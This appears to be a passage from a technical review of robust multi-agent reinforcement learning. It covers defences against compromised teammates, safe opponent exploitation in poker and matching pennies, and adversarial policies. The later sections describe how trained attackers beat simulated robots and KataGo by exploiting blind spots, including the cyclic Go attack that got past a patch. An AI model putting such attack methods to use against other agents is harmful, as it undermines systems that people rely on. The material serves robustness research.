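BATPAL had the best worst-case result in every environment, and it lost no performance when there was no attack, scoring between 0.98 and 1.00. It came first in 29 of the 40 combinations of attack and environment. The most convincing evidence is that it came first in 11 of the 12 cases involving the three attacks that were new to every team.

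Kazari and Dán write that BATPAL almost always beats the other robust methods even against the attacks those methods trained on, but their figures show this in only 7 of 12 cases. Gen-Maxmin did better than BATPAL against Gen-Maxmin's own training attacker in three of the four environments. In an additional StarCraft battle with eleven agents, BATPAL won 29% of games against EIR-MAPPO's training attacker, while EIR-MAPPO won 51%. A designer who knows what kind of attack to expect may therefore do better to train for it.

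For each attack, Kazari and Dán also trained a team that knew exactly what it was facing. In 2s3z, this team won 75% of games against ACT, while BATPAL won 72% without that knowledge. Against DYN-1, the informed team won 83% and BATPAL won 52%. An attacker that holds back to look normal does less damage but may be harder to identify.

The number of levels, K, can greatly affect the win rate. Against ACT in 2s3z, the win rate was 0.16 with three levels, 0.72 with four and 0.79 with five. Most other results changed much less. The jump from three levels to four suggests that training outcomes are sensitive, so a designer should try several values of K and repeat each run. With four levels, training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary MAPPO, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 times for EIR-MAPPO.

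### What the belief contributes

To see which parts of BATPAL mattered, Kazari and Dán trained versions with parts removed or replaced. One version had no belief network. Another received the attacker's true type (its identity and severity level) instead of a belief about it. A third was trained against four fixed attackers that differed in how they balanced damage against looking normal.

| Version | 2s3z, ACT | 2s3z, DYN-1 | Spread, ACT | Spread, DYN-1 |
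|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| No belief | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| True type supplied | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Fixed attackers | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Against ACT in 2s3z, removing the belief cut the win rate from 0.72 to 0.33. More surprisingly, replacing the belief with the truth cut the win rate almost as much, to 0.34.

Kazari and Dán's explanation is that the true type gives the severity of an attack but not what the attacker does. A team always given the correct label can learn one response per label, suited to the one attacker it met in training under that label. An unseen attacker of the same severity can behave quite differently, and the team then gives the wrong response. The learned belief depends on the attacker's behaviour, so if a new attacker acts partly like one training attacker and partly like another, the belief can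 be divided between them and shift during the game. This gives the policy more useful information than the label does.

This is plausible, and it resembles the collapse in cooperation when Weis and colleagues told agents whom they were facing. But a loss of memory could also explain the result. Kazari and Dán list the policy network as a simple feedforward network, while the belief network is recurrent. If the policy gets information about earlier steps only through the belief, then replacing the belief with a fixed label also removes the agent's memory. The version with no belief has the same problem. Giving the policy both the true label and its own recurrent network would separate the two explanations.

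In Spread, using the true type raised the score against DYN-1 from 0.67 to 0.78, and removing the belief made no difference against that attack. The learned belief is clearly valuable in 2s3z, but the evidence doesn't show that a learned belief is generally better than the true type.

A designer who wants to use the belief as an attack detector has to adjust it first. BATPAL trains with a uniform prior over the types, so at most about a fifth of its training episodes are free of attacks. If attacks are rare in deployment, the network will overestimate their probability unless the designer corrects the odds, as described earlier for trained type predictors.

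### What severity leaves out

BATPAL estimates an attack's severity rather than the attacker's intent, and severity is an incomplete substitute. If one compromised robot steals parts and another blocks a corridor, but both harm the reference team equally, they fall into the same level even though the best responses have little in common. The belief estimates who is probably compromised and how damaging the attack is, but gives the team no direct way to work out what to protect.

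An attacker whose aim does not reduce the team's reward has a severity of 0, the same as a loyal partner. One example is a compromised drone that does its job while secretly filming. The designer can address this only by including such harms in the team's reward or monitoring for them separately.

BATPAL also assumes that a compromised member is compromised from the start of the episode. This excludes attacks that take over a healthy member partway through, though a member compromised from the start can still wait before doing harm. Training never includes a mid-episode takeover, so the belief network may be slow to update its belief about a partner that has behaved well so far. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their agent with partners that changed at random times, and a designer could similarly train BATPAL with attacks that start at a random step.

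The main version allows for only one compromised member. To handle more, Kazari and Dán model a single attacker controlling all the compromised agents. The number of possible groups soon becomes a problem, since a team of ten contains 120 groups of three. They trained a team to handle three compromised members in the MMM battle and tested it against ACT. It won 32% of games with two compromised members, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin, but no method won any games with three.

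### Robustness without identifying anyone

MIR3, the method introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, needs neither a belief nor an attacker in training. It trains the team in ordinary, attack-free episodes but changes the reward to

r_t − λ I(h_t; a_t).

Here I(h_t; a_t) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, which measures how much the histories help predict the actions. It is zero if the actions don't depend on the histories. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

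The penalty discourages agents from depending on one another more than the task requires. It is based on the idea that a compromised member does much of its damage through the reactions of others. For example, if it runs off in the wrong direction, partners that have learned to follow it will leave the fight. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on a measure that combines normal performance with performance under the worst attacks.

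In tests on six StarCraft battles and a task where ten robots have to gather in one place, MIR3 withstood worst-case attackers better than four methods that prepare teams for such attackers: M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q. It also added little training time. In the gathering task, an epoch took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary team and between 1.57 and 2.82 for the other robust methods. On real robots, MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best of these methods.

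The researchers varied λ, which sets the size of the penalty, in one StarCraft battle and found that 0.0005 worked best. At higher values, the agents ignored too much of what they saw, and performance collapsed with or without an attacker. The researchers expect methods that train directly against attackers to do better when there are only a few possible threats.

MIR3 and BATPAL take nearly opposite approaches. A belief about a teammate is useful only if it changes what an agent does, and MIR3 penalises such changes. Agents can still react under a small penalty when the reward justifies it, but MIR3 trains them without compromised teammates, so they get no reward for detecting one. This makes MIR3 unsuitable when the team has to identify the compromised member to exclude or repair it. MIR3 is more attractive when there are too many possible attacks to train for and the team only needs to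 keep working.

A newer method deliberately disrupts cooperation during training, though it also doesn't identify compromised teammates. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly divide the team into two groups and use mutual information to find which parts of one group's observations reveal most about the other. An attacker then blanks out those parts and alters actions so that the groups can't coordinate. The team learns to work under these conditions, and Lee and colleagues report that it also copes better with missing members than teams trained with earlier methods.

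Neither the MIR3 researchers nor Kazari and Dán compared MIR3 with a method that keeps a belief about who is compromised. The large benchmark by Li, Mao and colleagues doesn't include this comparison either, because the robust method it retrained was ERNIE. Across its 82,620 experiments, training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of 18 tasks, and better settings alone improved ERNIE's robustness by an average of 66%. These results suggest that a fair comparison of MIR3 with BATPAL would tune both equally carefully and test them against the same attackers.

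A team might also try to improve its defence after deployment by learning from the attacks it meets. Sun and Wang prove that this can't guarantee security in general. Suppose a team can take either of two routes, and a compromised member can block everyone on one but do no harm on the other. While that member blocks no one, both routes always succeed, so the team can't learn which is safe. However many successful trips the team has made, it may well be on the unsafe route when the attacker acts.

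Sun and Wang's own learning method avoids this only if the attacks it sees are close to the worst possible. In that case, the average shortfall from the best secure policy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the attacks that occurred and the worst ones that could have. EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL search for damaging attacks in a simulator instead of relying on those that happen to occur. Their protection depends on how well that search worked and how closely the simulator matches the real system.

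## Deciding how far to rely on the model

In EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL, the team's policy learns during training how strongly to react to its belief. That reaction may be wrong against an opponent unlike those in the training pool, so a designer may also want an explicit rule for how far the agent should rely on its model.

### The trade-off in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The ego agent wins 1 point if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both players toss their coins, and each averages zero.

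Suppose the agent concludes that its opponent shows heads 60% of the time. The best response is to show heads every time, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round on average. If the opponent actually plays the equilibrium, every strategy earns zero on average, however good the model. If the opponent anticipates the best response, it always shows tails and takes 1 point a round.

The agent can compromise by playing the best response with probability p and tossing its coin otherwise:

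| Opponent | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows heads 60% of the time | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Tosses its coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anticipates the best response | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

The agent gains 0.2p if the model is right and can lose p if the opponent anticipates the agent. Suppose the opponent is the 60% player with probability q and otherwise anticipates the agent. The expected gain is then 0.2pq − p(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 5/6. The agent does best with p = 1 above that point and p = 0 below it, so an intermediate p makes sense only if the designer doesn't trust q and wants to cap the possible loss.

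An agent also gives up points while it waits for more evidence. After 100 rounds, the observed share of heads is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so the agent can only just tell a player who chooses heads 60% of the time from a fair coin, and by then it has given up 20 points.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) lists three reasons why a model may be wrong: the opponent changes its strategy, the observations are few and noisy, or the modeller's assumptions don't fit the opponent. Small errors do little harm. If the opponent shows heads only 55% of the time, the best response still earns 0.1 on average. Errors do much more harm when the opponent changes its strategy in response to the agent.

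### When a model improves play

How far to rely on the model matters only if modelling brings a gain. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging games, the gain came partly from better training and partly from using the model during play.

Agents were trained with and without the encoder under two learning rules. The one-step rule updates an action's value using the next reward plus the agent's estimate of later rewards. The three-step rule uses the next three rewards before adding the estimate. Food is rare in these games, so one-step updates rely mostly on estimates, and training is less stable.

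The maps are symmetric, so a player's fair share is half the food. Under the one-step rule on the map with scattered food, one of three runs without the encoder collapsed completely when visibility was poor. With good visibility, all three runs without the encoder finished at 37–46% of the fair share. No run with the encoder collapsed. Under the three-step rule, agents without the encoder reached 77–88% of the fair share, and agents with it reached at least 95%.

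The next table shows the encoder's lead on this map, in items of food per game, before and after Petran and Edelkamp blanked its output:

| Opponent | Visibility | Three-step: normal | Three-step: blanked | One-step: normal | One-step: blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager from training | Poor | 0.64 | −0.47 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Unseen forager | Poor | 0.31 | −0.37 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Tracker | Poor | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
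| Forager from training | Good | 0.41 | −0.07 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Unseen forager | Good | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| Tracker | Good | 0.02 | −0.10 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

When training was stable, blanking the output eliminated the lead in five of the six cases, so the agent had been using the predictions during play. When training was unstable, much of the lead remained, and nearly all of it against the tracker, so the encoder had mainly helped the agent learn a better policy.

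When training was stable, the encoder did not reliably help against the tracker, the opponent that follows the agent to deny it food. The tracker sees the whole map, races to the food nearest the agent, and waits there. In doing so, it gives up about 2.2 items to take about one from the agent.

The encoder was pretrained on games that included the unseen forager, so the forager was new only to the policy. The transfer result therefore shows that the policy can use predictions about a new opponent, but it does not show that the encoder can make such predictions about an unfamiliar kind of forager.

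A designer may be able to get much of the stability by simpler means. With good visibility, switching from one-step to three-step updates raised the score of the agent without an encoder by about 1.4 items, almost as much as adding the encoder did. Giving both agents a map of estimated food and opponent positions also helped the agent without an encoder. With the map, the encoder agent's average lead over the other agent, when each played the training opponent, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 items with good visibility, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with poor visibility. The case for the encoder is therefore strongest when the agent can see little.

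These are averages of three runs per setting, and the one-step figures for poor visibility on the scattered map leave out the collapsed run. The encoder also received a history of observations that the other agent lacked. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that this history, rather than goal inference, may have stabilised training.

### A model that never becomes right

More data doesn't always correct a model. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a method consistent if its model approaches an opponent's true, unchanging strategy. He shows that a leading method, Bayesian Best Response, is not consistent even in rock-paper-scissors.

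Bayesian Best Response draws a small number of complete strategies from a prior before play begins. It then updates the probability of each one with Bayes' rule and responds to their weighted average. Suppose the opponent chooses uniformly at random, and the method has drawn these three strategies:

| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
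| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The method can represent the opponent's strategy, which is the equal average of the three samples. But after t rounds with equal numbers of each move, the weight of each sample is proportional to the product of its three move probabilities raised to the power t/3. Sample A has the largest product, so its weight tends to 1 and is above 99% after 300 rounds. The agent then plays scissors every time, expecting to earn 0.2 points a round. It averages 0, and any opponent that notices can take 1 point a round from it.

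This is the same difficulty as with the courier who walked straight to the gate: Bayes' rule can only compare the candidates it has. Ganzfried's remedy is to search all possible strategies for the most probable one. Let y_r be the probability that the opponent's own choices follow the sequence of actions r. The method maximises

Σ_r (α_r − 1) log y_r + Σ_t log Σ_{r ∈ O_t} q_r y_r.

The first term comes from the prior, whose parameters α_r are at least 1. In the second term, O_t is the set of sequences that fit what the agent saw in game t, and q_r weights them by the probability of chance events such as the deal. If an opponent in poker folds, its card stays hidden, so O_t includes a sequence for each card it might have held. The expression is concave, so standard methods can find its global maximum.

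The remedy works only if the agent keeps collecting observations that together determine the opponent's strategy. Ganzfried points out that always playing the best response to the current model doesn't ensure this. An agent may have to make some lower-reward moves to see how the opponent reacts.

He tested the method in Kuhn poker on 100 random opponents, with 3,000 hands against each. The figures are expected winnings per hand, averaged over the opponents:

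| Strategy | Winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |
| Bayesian Best Response with ten samples | 0.557 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| True best response | 0.576 |

In this small game, inconsistency reduced earnings very little, and playing with either kind of model earned more than three times as much as equilibrium play. Ten samples would cover far less of a larger game. The opponents were also ideal for modelling, since they never changed and came from the prior the methods assumed. A consistent method gives no protection against an opponent that adapts.

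### Risking only what the opponent has given away

If even unlimited data may leave the model wrong, the agent needs a limit on its losses that doesn't depend on the model. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, let the agent risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. The rule uses a budget k and the game's equilibrium value v:

1. Start with k = 0.
2. In each round, consider only strategies with an exploitability of at most k. Play the one that earns most against the model.
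3. After seeing the opponent's move, add to k what the agent's strategy earns against that move on average, minus v.

A strategy with an exploitability of k earns at least v − k, so the budget never falls below zero. The budget is the running total of expected earnings above v, so the agent's expected earnings average at least v a round, whatever the opponent does.

Step 3 uses average earnings because actual winnings may be due to luck. Suppose an agent in matching pennies tosses its coin in the first round and, if it wins, risks the point by showing heads in the second. An opponent that shows tails in the second round wins the point back. The agent ends with 0 if it won the first round and with −1 on average if it lost, so it averages −½ overall and has not played safely.

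The rule also shows why some opponents can't be exploited without risk. In matching pennies, a coin toss earns zero against every move, so the budget never grows and the agent never deviates, even against a player who always shows heads. If the opponent also has a third move, forfeiting, that always loses it half a point, one forfeit raises the budget to 0.5. The agent can then play its best response with probability 0.5, losing at worst the half point it gained.

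A designer who can accept a small fixed loss can give the agent a starting budget. With a budget of 10 in matching pennies, the agent can show heads from the first round. An opponent that anticipates this wins 10 points before the agent goes back to tossing its coin. Against the 60% player, the chance of ever using up the budget is (0.4/0.6)^10, or less than 2%, and otherwise the agent keeps earning an average of 0.2 a round. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that in symmetric zero-sum games, a player can limit its expected loss to a constant and still win an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the opponent plays badly enough. This holds even if the player sees only what its chosen action earned.

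These rules require the agent to know an equilibrium and calculate exploitability. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that the rules have been applied successfully to small games, but that full-scale poker programs have to approximate the equilibrium using a simplified game. Such a program is already exploitable before it tries to exploit an opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a weaker standard, adaptation safety, under which exploiting an opponent must not make the agent more exploitable than it already was.

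### Setting an allowance for every hand

The agent may also get a fixed allowance in every round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) does this with an older idea, the restricted Nash response. This is the agent's equilibrium strategy in an altered game, where the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p and may otherwise play as it likes.

In matching pennies this adds nothing, because the restricted response is a coin toss until p passes 5/6 and always heads after that. But larger games contain many decisions, and a player can exploit some mistakes without becoming much more exploitable itself. In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, Li and Huang found an opponent against which p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Mixing the best response with equilibrium play, as in the first table above,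 gives a much worse trade-off between gain and exploitability.

Their method works as follows:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each of 12 kinds of situation. Keep a confidence interval for each frequency, of a type that stays valid however often the agent checks it.
2. Treat a frequency as a mistake only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
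3. Build a model that plays the equilibrium apart from these confirmed mistakes. For the size of each mistake, use the smallest value in the interval.
4. At set points in the match, try restricted responses to this model with higher or lower values of p.
5. Calculate the exploitability of each response in full, and adopt it only if it is within the allowance.

Step 5 doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's gain but can't push its expected loss above the allowance, even against an opponent that knows the agent's strategy. However, the allowance applies to every hand, so at 0.15 chips a hand, an opponent could win an average of up to 120 chips over an 800-hand match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would not allow any expected loss relative to equilibrium.

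Once play had settled against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, the method gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a rule that starts exploiting only after checking that doing so wins money. That rule never started exploiting any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. Mixing in the full best response with the same p led to an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand, 13.6 times the allowance. A version that played the full best response to the cautious model lost 0.66 chips a hand against one opponent, so the response needs a limit even when the model is cautious.

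Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands across three games, including hands against adaptive adversaries, and found none where the strategy exceeded its limit. The drawback is that the agent misses smaller mistakes. With the same 10-point margin, it would almost never act against the 60% player in matching pennies. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed any mistakes. Calculating exploitability in full also requires a game small enough to search completely.

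### Letting results choose between two policies

In most multi-agent reinforcement learning environments, nobody can calculate exploitability. An alternative is to keep a greedy policy that relies on the model and a conservative one that doesn't, and choose between them based on how well each has performed.

*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind, called GSCU. Before deployment, it learns an embedding for opponents' policies and trains a single policy that gives a best response to any embedding. During play, it keeps a probability distribution over the current opponent's embedding, so it doesn't have to assign the opponent to one type. The greedy policy is based on this distribution, while the conservative policy is fixed in advance.

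GSCU chooses between the two policies with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which picks one option at a time, receives only that option's result, and gradually favours the options that do better. The algorithm does not require results to follow a stable pattern, which matters when they depend on an opponent. Fu and colleagues show that choosing this way gives a better regret bound than sticking to either policy. They also report that GSCU did better than the best earlier methods in Kuhn poker and predator-prey, against opponents that were seen, unseen, mixed or adaptive.

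A later test shows that caution can reduce returns in a short encounter. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), which introduced the PACE method, gave agents 100 episodes of Kuhn poker with each of ten unfamiliar opponents. GSCU improved during play but didn't reach a good level in time. It started from a low base because its conservative policy was the game's equilibrium, which isn't designed to exploit opponents. PACE averaged 0.047 per episode, while the best of the other methods averaged 0.027.

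*The Cost of Blind Confidence* (ICML 2026) introduced SWAP, which also treats a model-based policy and a conservative one as competitors. The paper reports that agents relying on flawed opponent models do significantly worse than agents with no model. In its experiments, the conservative approach worked well when information was flawed and the model-based one worked well when it was reliable. SWAP outperformed existing methods in these situations.

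SWAP makes the choice with an algorithm called EXP4. In outline, EXP4 works like this:

1. Give each policy e a weight w_e, equal at the start.
2. Average the policies' action probabilities using these weights, and mix in a small probability γ of acting at random. Draw an action a from the result, and let P(a) be the probability it had.
3. Observe the reward r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Use r / P(a) as the estimated reward for that action and 0 for all others.
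4. Credit each policy with π_e(a) · r / P(a), where π_e(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action.
5. Multiply each weight by exp(ε × the credit), where ε is a small constant.

Dividing by P(a) compensates for how rarely the agent sees the results of unlikely actions. In matching pennies, suppose one policy always shows heads, the other tosses its coin, both have equal weight and γ = 0. The agent then shows heads with probability 0.75. If it wins with heads, the estimated reward is 1/0.75 = 1.33, so the first policy gets a credit of 1.33 and the second 0.67. If it wins with tails, the estimate is 4, and the credits are 0 and 2. A single result therefore updates both policies, whereas an algorithm that picks one policy learns only about that one.

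According to a deliberately crude analysis in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the expected shortfall against the better policy over T rounds grows no faster than

T^{2/3} (K log N)^{1/3},

where K is the number of actions and N the number of policies. Ignoring constant factors, in matching pennies this comes to 0.24 a round after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the best response to the 60% player earns only 0.1 a round more than a coin toss. Sharper analyses give better bounds, but the guarantee still means little in a short encounter.

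An opponent can also exploit the way the algorithm builds trust. Suppose it shows heads 60% of the time for 1,000 rounds, which puts the greedy policy 200 points ahead, and then switches to tails. The greedy policy now loses 1 point a round, but its total stays ahead of the coin toss for another 200 rounds, so the agent will probably have lost most of its winnings before it changes policy. Giving recent results more weight would shorten the delay but cause more switching by chance. Neither version helps if the attacker needs to succeed only once, because the algorithm has to lose with a policy to learn that it is dangerous.

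### Pulling the model towards equilibrium

The agent can also keep learning after deployment while hedging its choice of what to learn from. Shen's thesis includes one such method, safe adaptation, which is meant to let the agent adjust to a new opponent without becoming easy to exploit. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) describes the method for two-player zero-sum games.

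They start from Bayes' rule. With no information about the opponent, the agent should expect equilibrium play, so the equilibrium serves as the prior, and observed behaviour then moves the model away from it. Since the equilibrium is hard to compute, Shen and How replace it with an ensemble of opponents trained against an ensemble of ego agents. The opponent model minimises

D + λ_1 L_imitation + λ_2 L_reward.

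D measures how far the model's behaviour is from the ensemble's, and comes from a network trained to tell the two apart. L_imitation is large when the model gives a low probability to actions the real opponent took. L_reward is large when the model receives little reward against the ego agent, so reducing it trains the model to find the agent's weaknesses. The ego agent trains against this model while the model changes.

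The experiments used two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Two agents controlled different parts of each robot's body, one trying to move it forwards and the other backwards. Shen and How first trained an opponent to exploit the ego agent, then had the ego agent adapt using ten recorded episodes against that opponent. As the ego agent adapted, they trained a second opponent to exploit its changing policy.

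In the results, adaptation measures how well the agent did against the first opponent and robustness how well it did against the second. Shen and How scaled both scores so that the two reference agents in the top rows get 0 and 1:

| What the ego agent trains against | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first opponent itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
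| The ensemble only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The full opponent model | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Model without D | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model without L_imitation | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Model without L_reward | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

With the full model, the agent achieved at least half of the possible adaptation and kept most or all of its robustness. Without the pull towards the ensemble, it adapted slightly better but became even easier to exploit than an agent trained only on the first opponent. L_reward mattered for the ant but not for the swimmer.

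These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because Shen and How chose λ_1 and λ_2 using results against both test opponents. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on losses. Li and Huang's experiment showed that a more cautious model doesn't by itself make the response cautious. In matching pennies, an agent that lowers its estimate of the opponent's chance of showing heads from 60% to 55% still shows heads every time, and an opponent that anticipates this still wins 1 point a round. Shen and How's agent probably avoids the worst of these losses because it starts from a robust policy, changes it gradually, and trains against a model that also plays to win.

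### Outside zero-sum games

The guarantees of safe exploitation apply to two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent a minimum payoff against any opponent. This no longer holds with more players or partly shared interests. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests extending the restricted response to these games by assuming that each opponent follows the agent's model of it with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. The designer can set this probability separately for each opponent, according to how much data supports the model.

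An adaptive agent that is open to extortion also needs a reason to refuse a profitable but unfair deal. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents LAFF, an algorithm that searches through sub-algorithms, each suited to one class of opponent. When LAFF finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome. This is meant to remove the opponent's incentive to hold the agent below its fair share. Like mutual extortion, it works only on opponents that care about their own reward.

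## Testing the agent against opponents trained to beat it

Li and Huang could cap their agent's losses because their games were small enough for them to calculate its exploitability in full. In larger environments, the designer has to look for weaknesses by experiment, and which ones they find depends on the opponents they test against.

A test against a fixed set of opponents measures how well the agent does in the situations those opponents tend to create. Suppose an agent plays badly in one kind of situation that ordinary opponents create once in 10,000 games. A test of 1,000 games has a 90% chance of missing it, but an attacker that has studied the agent may be able to create it in every game. Shen and How therefore trained a fresh opponent against each finished agent, and other researchers have since used the same idea to attack much stronger players.

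### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play. They froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained an opponent against it. Because the victim no longer learns, the attacker faces a stationary environment and can be trained with an ordinary single-agent algorithm such as PPO. The attacker needs to observe the victim's actions but doesn't need access to its weights.

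The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps and the attackers for 20 million. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. An attacker playing as the blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

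A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone didn't explain the attacker's success. The attacker had found the particular positions that disrupted this runner's network.

Gleave and colleagues confirmed this by "masking" the runner. They replaced its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position, so it could no longer see what the blocker was doing:

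| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against normal blockers but almost never lost to one trained to beat it. The attack therefore worked through what the runner saw, and the runner could easily have won by ignoring the blocker.

The attack was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and beat one victim 88% of the time but did less well than normal opponents against two others. Attackers also did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants", which have fewer joints for the victim to observe. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what they observe,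 although ants and humanoids differ in other ways too.

### What this means for an agent that models others

Extra information never makes a perfect Bayesian agent do worse on average, because the agent can ignore whatever doesn't help. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it has learned to react to the behaviour in its training pool and may react arbitrarily to anything else.

An attacker can influence every embedding, hidden state and learned belief described so far, since they all depend on the co-player's behaviour. It doesn't need to outplay the policy if it can produce embeddings unlike those the policy was trained on. Memory alone doesn't prevent such attacks. In a penalty-kick game, the victims were LSTMs, and the attackers generally beat them more often than normal opponents did.

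Masking is an easy way to check for this problem. Petran and Edelkamp blanked their encoder's output to see whether the policy used it. Doing the same in games against an attacker shows whether the agent would play better without that output.

As a defence, Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim against the attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but a runner that trained only against the attacker forgot how to play normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced the forgetting. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. The new attackers won in a different way, by physically tripping the runner, so the retraining had probably removed some of the runner's original confusion.

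### Superhuman Go programs

Gleave's robots were not especially capable, so their weaknesses might simply have reflected poor play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and with a few thousand per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

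The attackers could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second, "cyclic" attacker, which won because KataGo misjudges whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones are safe. It won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 search visits, and 72% against the unpatched one at 10 million.

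The attackers lost to human amateurs, so skill at Go can't explain their wins. The cyclic attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

### Attempts to harden KataGo

Go looks like a good place to build a robust agent. The game is zero-sum, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a beginner how to avoid the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

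- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developer had added hand-made cyclic positions to a small share of its training games.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this nine times.
- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer.

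The first two defences worked well against the attackers that KataGo had trained against. New attackers still got through:

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, December 2023 network | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
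| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always failed once KataGo searched more deeply, and *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the table fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But attackers still took relatively little computation to train. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim.

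Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original one. A person would find them equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one more or less separately. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program then only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

The nine rounds also show how a test can mislead. Three of the intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the last attacker in the series beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training, so the three versions had seemed robust because the attacks on them were weak.

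*ResTNet* (2024), which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, significantly reduced the success rate of a known cyclic attacker, which had averaged 70.44%. However, the first two defences in the table show that a defence's success against a known attacker is a poor guide to how it will perform against a new one.

### Where Go stands in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that a transformer version, released that August, misreads complicated fights less often. Neither is much evidence about its robustness. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, a fixed pool of rather similar opponents, and the site warns that this may inflate the ratings slightly.

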